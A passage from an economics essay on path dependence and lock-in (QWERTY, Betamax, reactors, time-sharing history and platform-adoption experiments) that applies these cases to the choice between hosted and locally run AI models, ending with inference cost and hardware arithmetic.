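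The original reason for the QWERTY layout did not last. In 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter that let typists see their work and arranged its typebars differently. Kay says Dvorak's layout would have jammed less than QWERTY on such machines, but grants that QWERTY was by then locked in through the forces that David and Arthur describe. QWERTY had never suited Spanish well. Manufacturers had moved a few letters for Italian, French and German typists. Kay counted the pairs affected by those changes in a Spanish novel and found 1,330 with QWERTY and one with the Italian layout. Spanish speakers still got QWERTY, perhaps because manufacturers thought their market too small to justify a special version.

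QWERTY's dominance probably does little harm now. Kay notes that typing speed is only one of many things that now determine how much an office worker gets done. Galbraith and Kay add that QWERTY still dominates even though software can rearrange a computer keyboard at will. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because typists would still have to learn the new layout.

### How Betamax lost its lead

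An early lead is not always enough to win a market. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The electronics company RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, developed by JVC, in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and in mid-1979 it was outselling it two to one. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

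Liebowitz and Margolis, whose account draws on James Lardner's book *Fast Forward*, trace the reversal to the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one no bigger than a paperback, which at first held an hour of recording. JVC chose a larger one that held two hours, enough for a film. Both companies could extend the recording time by running the tape more slowly, which somewhat reduced picture quality, but VHS always stayed ahead because its cassette was larger. When Betamax reached two hours, VHS reached four, which was enough for a football game. *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS in two of four reviews, preferred Betamax in one and found no difference in the other, though many people remember Betamax as having the better picture.

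Arthur used video recorders as an example of luck deciding a market, and said that VHS and Betamax started at about the same time with roughly equal shares. Betamax's two-year head start contradicts this. It also counts against any simple theory that the first technology to get ahead will stay ahead, since buyers left Betamax over a feature they cared about.

The case is less damaging to the idea of increasing returns. People wanted to swap tapes and rent films, and once VHS was ahead it took nearly the whole market. In Arthur's model, Betamax had a lead but had not reached the barrier, because most households had not bought a recorder yet and could still choose either format. A format slightly better than VHS would have found it much harder to gain buyers in 1985, when rental shops and homes were full of VHS tapes.

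### Light-water reactors

Nuclear reactors are a proposed case of lock-in in which a large early customer had different needs from later ones. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, a 1990 article in the *Journal of Economic History*, the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted it for submarines and paid for much of its development. A submarine needs a compact reactor, while an electricity company mainly needs cheap and reliable power. Light water had a long head start by the time a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched before other designs were ready to compete.

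Cowan took up the view that light water was inferior to some of the alternatives, which included gas-cooled reactors like Britain's and Canada's heavy-water design. This is the uncertain part of the argument, because engineers learned a great deal from building and running light-water reactors, and nobody knows how cheap or safe the other designs would have become with the same money and practice. Comparing the reactors that countries built cannot settle the question, because their costs also depended on local regulation, programme size and how well each project was managed.

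Liebowitz and Margolis raise the same problem about electric cars. A century of work on batteries might have made electric cars better than petrol ones, but the claim depends on knowledge that nobody acquired. They call such cases "hypothetical path dependence" and say that nobody can prove or disprove such claims.

Liebowitz and Margolis do, however, accept part of Cowan's theoretical case. In a separate model, Cowan supposed that each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals more about how good it is. Private buyers have too little reason to pay for trials that mostly benefit others, so they may settle on a technology too soon, while a central planner would experiment for longer. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that this is a market failure that someone could in principle correct. The model does not show whether more trials of gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would have repaid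 their cost.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which helps separate claims that had been conflated in discussions of these cases. The first involves no inefficiency. A factory may keep one system for powering its machinery for decades, and its owners may have fully accounted for that when they chose it. In the second, people learn only in hindsight that another choice would have been better, so they could not have avoided the regret.

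Third-degree path dependence is an error that people could have remedied. When they made the choice, somebody knew that the benefits of an alternative would exceed its costs, and there was a feasible way to obtain it, but they did not adopt it. The term also covers a present failure to switch if people know that the benefits of switching exceed the full cost.

Liebowitz and Margolis judge whether an alternative was "feasible" by a test they call remediability, which they take from the economist Oliver Williamson. It compares the actual outcome with an arrangement that people could really have set up, including the cost of setting it up and running it. If persuading every owner of a video recorder to change formats would cost more than the better format is worth, keeping the old format is efficient. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, criticises defenders of David who think it is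 enough to show that people at the time knew of a better keyboard. By the remediability test, they must also show that some other institution would have done a better job of choosing the standard.

David's 1985 article makes a first-degree claim that one event led to another. Its ten-day figure also supports a third-degree claim, because retraining that pays for itself in ten days is an obvious remedy. Without that figure, a third-degree claim would have to show that schools, offices and manufacturers could have coordinated a switch to Dvorak for new typists, at a cost below the value of typing a few per cent faster. None of the typing trials tested this.

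### Explaining an outcome and judging it

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replies that path dependence is a property of a process and does not require a bad result. It is enough to show that several paths were feasible at some past turning point, and that whatever selected one had little to do with the consequences that interest us now. Each path must also have been stable enough that people who took it would not soon return to a common one. The selection need not have been random or foolish. If Cowan is right, the Navy chose light water for submarines for sound reasons unrelated to the price of civilian electricity.

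A process can be path dependent without any loss of efficiency, because several of its possible outcomes may be equally efficient. David says that to show a market failed, one must also show that the feedback that made several outcomes possible kept prices from guiding people to the best one.

This is a fair defence of the concept, but David's earlier article had called QWERTY the wrong system, so Liebowitz and Margolis were answering a claim he had made. Since then the two sides have often addressed different questions. David wants to explain why we have this keyboard and not another, while Liebowitz and Margolis want to know whether anyone could have done better. The jamming typebars help answer David's question but don't settle theirs.

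The two sides also measure inefficiency against different baselines. An online reading guide, *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, calls it inefficient to stay with an old technology even when the gain from a new one would not cover the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis count the switching cost like any other cost, so they consider staying efficient in that case. David objects that this treats the existing system as unavoidable at every step. A firm that patches a badly designed computer system each year may be right to do so every time, yet spend more in total than a better system would have cost at the start. David's example is the "millennium bug" in software that stored years as two digits, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix.

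They also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis expect anyone who alleges a market failure to identify a feasible improvement. David answers that economic theory gives no reason to presume the market chose well where strong feedback exists, so those who say it did should have to prove it. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David calls this test circular because it assumes that someone in the market would correct any mistake the market made. His objection is strong where many firms would have to switch together, but weaker for McCloskey's insurer, which could have kept much of the benefit of faster typing for itself, although it would have had to retrain each new typist it hired.

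### Applying the test to hosted AI

Imagine an insurer that chose hosted models when hosted and local systems both seemed likely to cost 100 a year for the same work. If that forecast was right, and the insurer now stays with hosted models because it has built its software around them, this is first-degree path dependence. The evidence would be that a local system built with equal care would cost no less on the insurer's own tasks, counting all costs, including staff and idle hardware.

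Now suppose that local deployment turns out to cost 80 a year. Switching would save the insurer 100 over the five years that a server might last, but rewriting software and hiring technicians would cost 120. The insurer is right not to switch, though it may wish it had chosen local deployment at the start. If nobody could have foreseen the lower cost, this is second-degree path dependence. To establish that nobody could have, a researcher would need records from the time of the purchase, such as quotes for servers, results of pilot projects and forecasts of hardware prices. A benchmark run years later can show that local deployment would have been the better choice, but not that the insurer could have known this at the time.

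Suppose next that ten insurers could share technicians and tools, cutting the cost of moving to 60 each. Each would gain 40 from moving, before the cost of organising the group. If organising costs each insurer 50, hosting is still the efficient choice. If it costs 10, each insurer loses 30 by staying, and if they know this and still do not move, the error is of the third degree. Evidence for such an error would include the firms' own trials of local models, a costed plan for moving together, and an explanation of why no supplier had offered to organise the move for a fee. Complaints about lock-in would not be enough. Laboratory experiments can test part of the explanation by showing whether people manage to leave a shared option they know is inferior.

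So far these sums include only buyers' gains and losses. Liebowitz and Margolis define third-degree path dependence by the total benefit to society, which includes people who never bought anything. Suppose each firm that leaves hosting leads to an average of 40 in harm to outsiders, from misuse that a host would have stopped. If the firms moved together, each would gain 30, but society would have a net loss of 10 per firm. Staying with hosting would then be better overall, even though the buyers would prefer to leave.

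The effect can also run the other way. Hosts may hold the records of many firms' customers, and a leak would harm those customers more than the firms. If the expected harm exceeds what firms save by using hosted models, hosting can be the wrong outcome even when every buyer is content with it. Prices and market shares would not reveal either problem, because the people harmed take no part in the purchase.

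## How computing moved between shared and owned machines

The history of business computing is a closer precedent for hosted AI than the typewriter is. Since the 1960s, businesses have moved computing work onto outside companies' machines, back onto their own, and then out again.

In 1960 a computer was usually a mainframe, a large machine that an organisation bought or rented and kept on its own premises. Users handed in their jobs and waited for the results. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once by switching between them too quickly for most to notice. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* dates the first public paper on the idea to 1959 and the first demonstration, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to November 1961. By 1965 companies were selling time-sharing over telephone lines.

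In today's terms, a time-sharing service was a hosted deployment, while a mainframe used only by its owner's staff was a local one, even if hundreds of people shared it.

| Move | Hardware and communication | Software and administration | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| To time-sharing, from 1965 | Large machines gave more computing per dollar, but customers paid for a terminal and a telephone line | The service ran the machine and offered ready-made programs | Scientists and engineers, then smaller firms |
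| To minicomputers, from the late 1960s | Integrated circuits made a machine for one department affordable | Technical staff wrote and maintained their own programs | Laboratories, factories and engineering offices |
| To personal computers, from the late 1970s | Microprocessors made a machine for one person affordable, with no line to rent | People bought programs on disk and looked after their own machines | Hobbyists, then office workers |
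| To networked clients and servers, from the late 1980s | Cheap local networks linked desktop machines to servers that the firm owned | Firms divided programs between desk and server, and needed administrators again | Individual departments, with firms' central records following later |
| To cloud computing, from the 2000s | Fast internet connections made distance cheap | The provider installs, repairs and updates the software | Start-ups and small firms |

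### The computer utility

*The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964) described an "information utility" that would sell computing much as power companies sell electricity. Three cents would light a large bulb all night or buy about 30,000 additions, before overheads. The overhead of supervising many users' programs and moving them around in memory could multiply the cost several times, and long jobs waited when demand was heavy. Greenberger thought machines designed for sharing might solve these problems, and that one or two giant firms would probably dominate the industry.

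Greenberger also foresaw that the utility would learn a great deal about its customers. It could charge for processing a sale and then charge again for data about that sale. Greenberger welcomed this use of usage monitoring as a source of income and expected it to help researchers and planners.

The economic case for sharing looked strong. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, started from Grosch's law, a rule from the 1940s that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost, so twice the money buys four times the power. Selwyn then analysed the running costs of 1,039 US government installations and estimated that doubling the rent on the machines raised total expenses, including staff and supplies, by about 70%. If Grosch's law also held, doubling the rent cut the cost of each unit of computing by more than half.

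Even so, most installed computers were fairly small. Selwyn reported that many firms wanted their own machine to protect their data and decide whose job ran first. Computing was a small part of their expenses, so they saw little reason to save money by sharing with other firms, some of which might be competitors. Switching was also expensive, because a program written for one machine might not run even on another of the same type.

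Many customers of time-sharing companies did not own a computer. Time magazine reported in the 1960s that most small and medium-sized companies still found computers too expensive, and that General Electric and Control Data were offering them time on a shared one. According to the Computer History Museum's *Tymshare, Inc*, two former General Electric engineers founded Tymshare in 1964, aiming mainly at scientific users, and the company later expanded into business work.

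The time-sharing industry grew quickly. Datapro's *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services* (1970), a buyers' guide, forecast annual revenues of around $2 billion by 1975. The 1971 edition reported that revenues had risen from $20 million in 1966 to $400 million in 1971, but cut the 1975 forecast to about $1.3 billion.

### Why users bought small machines

Between 1965 and 1975, integrated circuits cut the cost of computing power by a factor of a hundred. The lower cost alone doesn't explain why users left shared machines, since large computers used integrated circuits too.

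Suppose sharing a machine always halves the cost of computing, but a terminal, a telephone line and the inconvenience of relying on an outside company cost a department $5,000 a year. If the department's work would cost $100,000 a year on its own machine, sharing saves it $45,000. After the price of computing falls a hundredfold, the same work costs $1,000 on its own machine and $5,500 through a service. The department is then better off with its own machine, even though sharing still halves the cost of the computing itself.

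That result depends on the department's workload staying the same. If lower prices lead it to do a hundred times as much computing, its own machine would again cost $100,000 a year, and sharing would again save $45,000. Cheap hardware therefore favours ownership for tasks whose size stays roughly fixed, such as payroll or a department's budget.

Personal computers first attracted people who had small tasks or liked to tinker. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had used time-sharing terminals in high school, and Quartz reports that their high cost influenced the design of Apple's first consumer computer. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008), in *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*, find that time-sharing remained a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer began to make it obsolete.

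eWeek describes a rapid boom and bust around 2000 among companies that rented out applications over the internet, an early attempt to bring back hosted software. Survivors such as Salesforce later prospered by selling "software as a service". Hosting also shifted control of updates to the provider. Tech Brew's *How the rise of SaaS transformed the tech industry* (2025) recalls that a program loaded from a disk used to stay on the buyer's computer permanently. A cloud provider can change the program for every customer at once.

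### Competition between platforms

In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) examine thirty years of this history and argue that the important competition was between platforms, not firms. A platform is a set of standard components, such as a type of machine and the programs that run on it, around which buyers and sellers organise their work. One example was IBM's System/360 family of mainframes. Customers had invested in its software and trained their staff on it, and suppliers had designed products for it.

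A rival selling similar machines to the same customers had to persuade them to abandon their existing investments. General Electric and RCA both competed with IBM in mainframes, and both had left the computer business by the early 1970s, even though RCA had made its Spectra computers compatible with IBM's System/360.

The challengers that did succeed started with customers whom mainframes served badly. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold minicomputers to scientists and engineers, who wanted to work directly with a machine and could write their own programs. Personal computers were sold to another group of new users. These platforms improved while they had their own markets to themselves, and only later competed for the established platform's customers. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this "indirect entry".

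US government records show DEC making that move. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (Greenstein, 1990) lists the general-purpose systems that federal agencies acquired from each supplier. DEC supplied under 4% of them from 1972 to 1979. From 1980 to 1983 it supplied 25%, more than any other company. These are counts of machines, so a small DEC system counts as much as a large mainframe.

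Companies that led one era of computing often did poorly in the next. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) studies IBM and Microsoft and attributes part of this to the difficulty of running an old business and a new one inside the same firm. A company that sells hosted AI could face a similar problem if it also sold local models, because each customer who moved to a local model would stop paying for the hosted one.

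### What an installed base was worth

Greenstein also measured the advantage a supplier gained from already having systems in an office. The main analysis covered 559 mainframe purchases by federal offices between 1972 and 1983, or 613 if systems designed by General Electric and RCA are included. No office had previously had systems from more than one supplier. Greenstein used a statistical model to estimate the odds that an office would choose each of five suppliers, accounting for the type of office, the size of the system and its intended use.

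Suppliers had an advantage in offices where they already had a system installed. In the most detailed version of the model, an installed system multiplied the odds that an office would choose that supplier over a rival by about 17, before any adjustment for the system's age and size. The amount an office had already spent with a supplier made little consistent difference. Greenstein suggests this would make sense if most switching costs were one-off, such as setting up an operating system and training staff.

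IBM was an exception. Surveys found that about 90% of its private customers stayed with it, but federal offices with IBM systems chose IBM again in only 56% of their purchases. Many people blamed politics, because Congressman Jack Brooks, who helped oversee federal computer purchases, had a reputation for favouring IBM's rivals.

Greenstein found another explanation in the incompatibility between IBM's own machines. Many offices still had IBM's old 1400 series, whose programs did not carry over easily to newer IBM models. These offices had to convert their programs whichever supplier they chose, and having an old IBM system gave IBM no measurable advantage. Offices with a System/360 or its successor, the 370, could upgrade without converting, and IBM won their business about as often as other existing suppliers kept their own customers. In the published version, Greenstein (1993) calls this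 possibly the first econometric measurement of how incompatibility affects competition.

The study can't show how much of the advantage came from switching costs. An office might choose the same supplier again because leaving would be expensive, or because it liked the machines. The comparison between IBM's product lines shows that compatibility mattered, but offices with newer IBM systems may also have had needs that IBM met better.

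The study also measures only lock-in to a supplier. Its statistical model leaves out offices that bought a minicomputer or nothing, so it can't be used to tell whether offices were locked in to mainframes. An office could keep buying mainframes from IBM while its engineers bought minicomputers from DEC.

### Old machines alongside new ones

In 1983, IBM still had more general-purpose systems in federal offices than any other supplier, though its total had fallen from 1,205 in 1971 to 661. Some of that drop may have come from offices replacing several small IBM machines with one larger one. Tymshare's data network kept running until 2004, twenty years after the company was sold, according to IEEE Spectrum.

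Cloud computing also grew alongside an older arrangement. In 2008 Hayes wrote in Communications of the ACM that software sold in boxes still dominated the market, although innovation was moving to the cloud. When one kind of computing replaced another, people often put new work on the new machines and left the old work where it was. In a similar shift in AI, hosted use could keep growing while local use grew faster.

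### How well the comparison fits AI

The price of a given level of AI capability is falling, as the price of computing did, and some buyers want control for the same reasons as Selwyn's firms. The history suggests that they will move fixed tasks to their own machines first. An insurer that only needs a model to sort letters by department gains little from a better hosted model once a local one sorts them accurately. The money that hosting still saves may then be too little to outweigh the insurer's wish to keep its letters in-house.

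For other tasks, there is no obvious point at which a better model stops being useful. A firm that uses AI to write software may want the best model available every year because it can take on harder work, much like the department that spent its savings on a hundred times as much computing. Users with such tasks have a reason to stay with hosted models as long as the best ones keep improving. Many early buyers of personal computers had no such reason to stay with mainframes, since a faster mainframe did not make last year's spreadsheet any less useful.

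The programs that made personal computers popular fit in the memory of cheap machines, but the most capable language models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Owning a computer also saves less on communication than it once did. A time-sharing customer who bought a computer could save the price of a terminal and a telephone line, but an insurer that installs a local model will still pay for its internet connection.

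Changing suppliers is also much easier now. A prompt in plain English works with many models, whereas a program from the 1970s might need rewriting. Greenstein's evidence suggests that this should weaken an existing AI supplier's advantage. Local models benefit when a firm's own server accepts the same requests as the hosted service. As with routing services, though, easier switching between hosts does not by itself help them.

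Perhaps the most important difference is that hosted AI has led from the start. History of Computer Communications recounts that in 1969 people were still only predicting that outside computing services would overtake in-house computing. The personal computer therefore displaced a service that had never handled most of the world's computing. None of these episodes shows users leaving a hosted service that had been dominant from the beginning.

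### What the precedent can say about timing

The commercial time-sharing industry declined about fifteen years after its first services appeared. Over the first ten of those years, the cost of computing power fell a hundredfold, halving about every eighteen months, yet time-sharing revenues rose twentyfold between 1966 and 1971. Rapid growth in hosted AI could therefore still be followed by a move to local models, but rapidly falling hardware costs do not mean that such a move is close.

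We can't predict from this history when AI might shift between shared and owned machines. There were only a few shifts, each dependent on the one before, and costs fell a hundredfold long before personal computers had the software to attract office workers. Greenberger predicted that online computing services might be as common as the telephone by 2000, which would have looked wrong in 1985 but looked roughly right by 2010.

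Greenberger did not foresee the years in between, when millions of people did their computing on machines that no outside company could monitor. A similar period in AI would matter for misuse detection even if most users eventually returned to hosted models.

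## Laboratory experiments on technology adoption

Historical cases often leave unclear whether the losing technology was better and whether the same competition would end the same way again. In a laboratory, economists can decide in advance which option is better and repeat the competition with new groups. Hossain and Morgan (2009) did this in *The Quest for QWERTY*, where they gave one option a head start, and believed they were the first to do so.

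### A head start for the worse platform

Hossain and Morgan put people in groups of four, with two players on each side of a market, like two buyers and two sellers. Each market had two platforms and lasted 15 periods. Players earned more when people from the other side used the same platform, and less when their competitor did. Each platform charged a fee. For the first five periods, everyone had to use the same platform, usually the worse one. For the last ten, players could choose freely each period.

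In one version of the experiment in Heggedal and Helland's *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), each player earns 7 points a period after the fee if all four use the worse platform, and 9 if all four use the better one. A player who leaves the worse platform alone has nobody to trade with and earns 1, but a buyer and a seller who leave together still earn 7 each. Even leaving alone is a fairly small risk, because the player loses 6 points in one period and recovers them after three periods on the better platform if the others follow.

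Eighty people each played in three markets, with new groups every time, for a total of sixty markets. In every market, all the players ended up on the same platform, and it was never the worse one, whether the better platform charged the higher or the lower fee. According to a summary from HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, when the better platform arrived second and cost more, it took four periods to reach 90% of the market. When the better platform came first, some players tried the second one but lost interest after two periods.

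Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck exists mainly in the minds of theorists. Sixty markets are too few to support quite so strong a claim. Even if one market in twenty got stuck, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none stuck in sixty independent markets. These markets were also not fully independent, because each person played in three.

The kind of head start matters more than the number of markets. The rules forced players to use the worse platform at first, so they could not infer from its lead what the others preferred. The restriction also ended for everyone at once. When Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment, 60 to 65% of players moved to the better platform in the first free period, so players who switched seldom did so alone.

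The head start also had no lasting effect on payoffs. Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs do not allow for people learning by using a technology, or for products being developed around it. Suppose each period that a group spends on a platform permanently adds half a point to what everyone earns there. After the five forced periods, the worse platform would pay 9.5 and the unused one only 9. Either platform would improve at the same rate with further use, so the group would do best to stay, although it would be earning 2 points more per period if it had started on the other platform.

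### Groups that failed to settle

Heggedal and Helland recruited 108 students at a Norwegian business school. Three of their six sessions used Hossain and Morgan's payoffs, and the other three raised one number in each payoff table. In buyer-and-seller terms, this was the reward for being the only seller on the worse platform when both buyers were there. In the version described above, it rose from 8 points to 19. A seller can't keep earning that reward for long, because the other seller, alone on the better platform, earns 1 point and would gain by returning to compete. Standard theory implies that raising the reward should not matter, since a seller in that position already had no reason to move.

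In the last of the three markets that each student played, the better platform's share of choices was above 80% in all twelve groups with the original payoffs, but ranged from 5% to 78% in the fifteen groups with the raised payoff. Heggedal and Helland attribute the failure to settle on the better platform to people's habit of repeating whatever has paid them well before.

These groups did not get stuck on the worse platform either. Their members changed platform in 27% of periods, compared with 4% in the groups with the original payoffs. Unlike Hossain and Morgan, Heggedal and Helland found that a head start had a lasting effect. When the payoff was raised, players were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had been given a head start. With the original payoffs, the difference was 9 points, though that estimate is less certain. An early lead for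 the worse platform can therefore reduce a group's earnings without locking the group in.

People seem to want to gather on one platform even when it is no better than the alternative. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* describes a follow-up in which groups of four or eight converged on one of two identical platforms. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, report that players moved to the more efficient platform when quality was the main difference. However, Heggedal and Helland point out that in some of that study's games, the worse platform was the safer choice for someone unsure what others would do, and players chose the better one only 50 to 60% of the time.

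Keser, Suleymanova and Wey (2012) studied this kind of risk in *Technology Adoption in Markets with Network Effects*. They define a technology's critical mass as the smallest share of users that makes it the best choice for everyone else. Suppose ten firms are choosing between two tools. The first is worth 5 to a firm that uses it alone, plus 0.5 for each other firm that uses it. The second is worth 1 to a firm that uses it alone, plus 1 for each other firm. If all ten choose the same tool, the second gives each of them 10 and the first gives 9.5. But a firm should choose the second only if it expects at least six of the other nine to choose it, whereas it should choose the first if it expects at least four of them to choose that one.

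In their experiment, both considerations helped explain what people chose: how much everyone would gain by agreeing on a technology, and how risky it was to choose it without knowing what others would do. They also found that a technology's value to a lone user can be a rough guide to how risky it is to choose. A tool that works well without other users therefore has an advantage over one that needs them, even if the second would be better for everyone.

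### Eight versions of one music market

Unlike players in the platform experiments, people choosing music have no table that lets them work out which option is better. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them free songs by 48 little-known bands.

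One participant in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero, and the same market then developed separately in each world. Participants who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars, and then decided whether to download it.

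The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first run, each person saw the songs in a grid, in a different random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing the counts. Popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. The differences were larger than those between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second run. Songs that did best in the group that saw no counts rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any other result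 was possible.

The second run both made popularity easier to see and gave popular songs the best places on the screen. People may click on whatever is at the top of a list just because it is there. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, later found that social influence does not have to make a market unpredictable, and that much depends on how a site arranges what it shows.

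In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. They inverted the song ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Among 12,207 participants, most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained popularity.

The better option may just need more time to recover than most experiments allow. For *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019), van de Rijt collected enough choices to let each trial run until the result had settled, and the better option won every time. Even when many people follow the crowd, a worse option gradually loses its lead if enough others choose the better one.

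According to *The marginal majority effect* (2024), a group gets stuck on the worse option when a small majority influences people's choices more than the difference in quality does. Suppose 60% of people would choose the better of two apps without knowing what others chose. If seeing the worse app slightly ahead lowers that to 55%, most new users still choose the better app and the gap closes. If it lowers that to 45%, the worse app's lead grows. The paper's experiments on both facts and tastes fit this rule.

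### Why the experiments gave different results

The table compares the two main designs with the position of a software developer choosing where to run a model.

| Condition | Platform experiment | Music market | Developer choosing a hosted or local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Four | About 700 in each world | Thousands of firms, plus colleagues |
| How visible quality is | Shown in a payoff table | Known only by listening | Testable on the developer's own tasks, at some cost |
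| Repeated choice | Ten free choices | One visit, with several songs | Possible at every request, but slower where it needs new hardware |
| Result of choosing differently from everyone else | Loss of almost all earnings | No penalty | Most of the benefit remains, but help may be harder to find |
| What an early lead leaves behind | Habits and expectations | A permanent download count | Tools, skills, contracts and a reputation |

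In a group of four, each player is a quarter of the market and can persuade the others to follow with a single move, whereas a listener among 700 has no such influence and no reason to seek it. Platform players also started each period afresh, and a platform that everyone had left had no users, while a song kept all its downloads, so an early lucky run continued to attract attention after it had ended.

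The penalty for moving alone can't explain the difference by itself. Groups moved in the platform experiment despite a severe penalty, and early luck had lasting effects in the music market even though there was no penalty. Unlike music listeners, platform players knew what they were missing. The median participant in the music market played one song and downloaded none, so few people would discover a good song near the bottom of the list.

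### What carries over to hosted and local models

Developers deciding which models to try are somewhat like listeners in the music market. There are too many models to test them all, so a list of the most used ones saves time. Such a list can unintentionally favour hosted models. OpenRouter can count only requests made through its own service, so a firm that runs a model on its own server adds nothing to that model's score. But a developer who has narrowed the choice to two models can run both on a few hundred real tasks, and so can judge quality much more easily than a teenager choosing among 48 unknown songs could.

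A developer usually loses less by moving alone than a platform player does. In Keser, Suleymanova and Wey's terms, a local model has a high value to a lone user, so firms that stay with hosting are probably not waiting for others to move first. Moving alone is riskier for a firm that depends on volunteers to maintain its software.

Hossain and Morgan's *When Do Markets Tip?* predicts that one platform will dominate when platforms differ in quality and each participant can join only one. Developers can use both hosted and local models, so laboratory results in which one platform won the whole market are a poor guide to how the two will divide it.

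Other differences make leaving harder for firms than it was for students. The students in Heggedal and Helland's experiment earned an average of 196 kroner in about 75 minutes, slightly more than a research assistant's hourly pay. A developer who moves a working product to a local model risks outages and lost customers. High stakes give a firm good reason to test alternatives thoroughly, but also to keep a system that already works.

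Contracts also make it difficult for firms to move together. The platform players were all free to choose at the same time, whereas firms' agreements with cloud companies end on different dates. A group of firms that wanted to share technicians might have to wait years before all its members could move.

The largest omission is what firms build up over time. The worse platform's head start lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody had written software for it or hired staff who knew only how to use it. A firm that has built on one provider's interface for three years has done both. An experiment closer to that firm's situation would let platforms improve with use, charge players for switching and let them switch at different times. Bozzo notes that payoffs like Arthur's are easy to tune so that groups lock in quickly. Producing lock-in would therefore prove little, but researchers could vary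 the payoffs to learn how large an accumulated advantage must be before people stop leaving.

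## Measured cost and capability of hosted and local models

Hosted models could keep their lead without lock-in by being cheaper or better than anything users could run themselves, and for many users they are both. Much of the cost advantage comes from users sharing a machine, regardless of who owns it.

### Why sharing a machine makes tokens cheap

To generate a token, a machine must read all of the model's active parameters from memory. In some models, every parameter is active for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they take up a lot of memory, but the machine reads only part of it each time.

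If a model has 30 billion active parameters stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, generating a token normally means reading 15 GB from memory. A machine that reads 300 GB a second can therefore give one user at most 20 tokens a second, however fast its processor is. Some software exceeds this limit by having a small model guess the next several tokens and the large model check them in a single read.

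A server can fetch each parameter from memory once and apply it to many users' requests, which engineers call batching. With 64 users waiting, the same memory traffic could yield 1,280 tokens a second in total. The real gain is smaller because the processor eventually becomes the bottleneck, each conversation needs some memory of its own, and in a mixture-of-experts model different requests use different parameters.

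The table applies the same calculation to machines described by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*.

| Machine | Memory | Memory speed | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB a second | Model does not fit |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 128 GB | 546 GB a second | 36 |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card | 48 GB | 960 GB a second | 64 |
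| Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip | 141 GB | 4,800 GB a second | 320 |
| Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip | 192 GB | 8,000 GB a second | 533 |

A B200 generates 533 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read, so one person chatting with it would leave most of its capacity unused. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave each machine one request at a time, the B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as the Mac. Handling 64 requests at once raised the B200's figure another 11 to 20 times. If the two gains multiply, a busy B200 is roughly 18 to 46 times as energy-efficient as a Mac with a single user.

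### Idle time and staff

A firm with its own server can batch its employees' requests too, but it pays for the server even when nobody is working. A host can serve customers in other time zones during those hours.

Whether a private server saves money depends on how much the firm uses it. If a server running constantly would produce a million tokens for 20 cents, and a host charges 50 cents, the firm saves money only by using more than 40% of the server's capacity. A server used eight hours a day for 20 days a month is running only 22% of the time. An insurer could raise that share by having the server process old claims overnight.

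Staffing is mostly a fixed cost, so it takes up a larger share of small users' costs. In a developer survey published in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge of using open models, 23% named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling, and 17% said the models were not good enough.

Idle time matters much less when the user already owns the machine. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) points out that millions of laptops and other devices contain unused AI chips. If a laptop draws 60 watts and produces 20 tokens a second, generating a million tokens takes about 14 hours and uses about 12 cents of electricity. In August 2025, OpenRouter listed a hosted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 45 cents per million output tokens. The laptop's owner would save 33 cents per million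 tokens, which is unlikely to motivate anyone to run a model at home.

### Break-even studies

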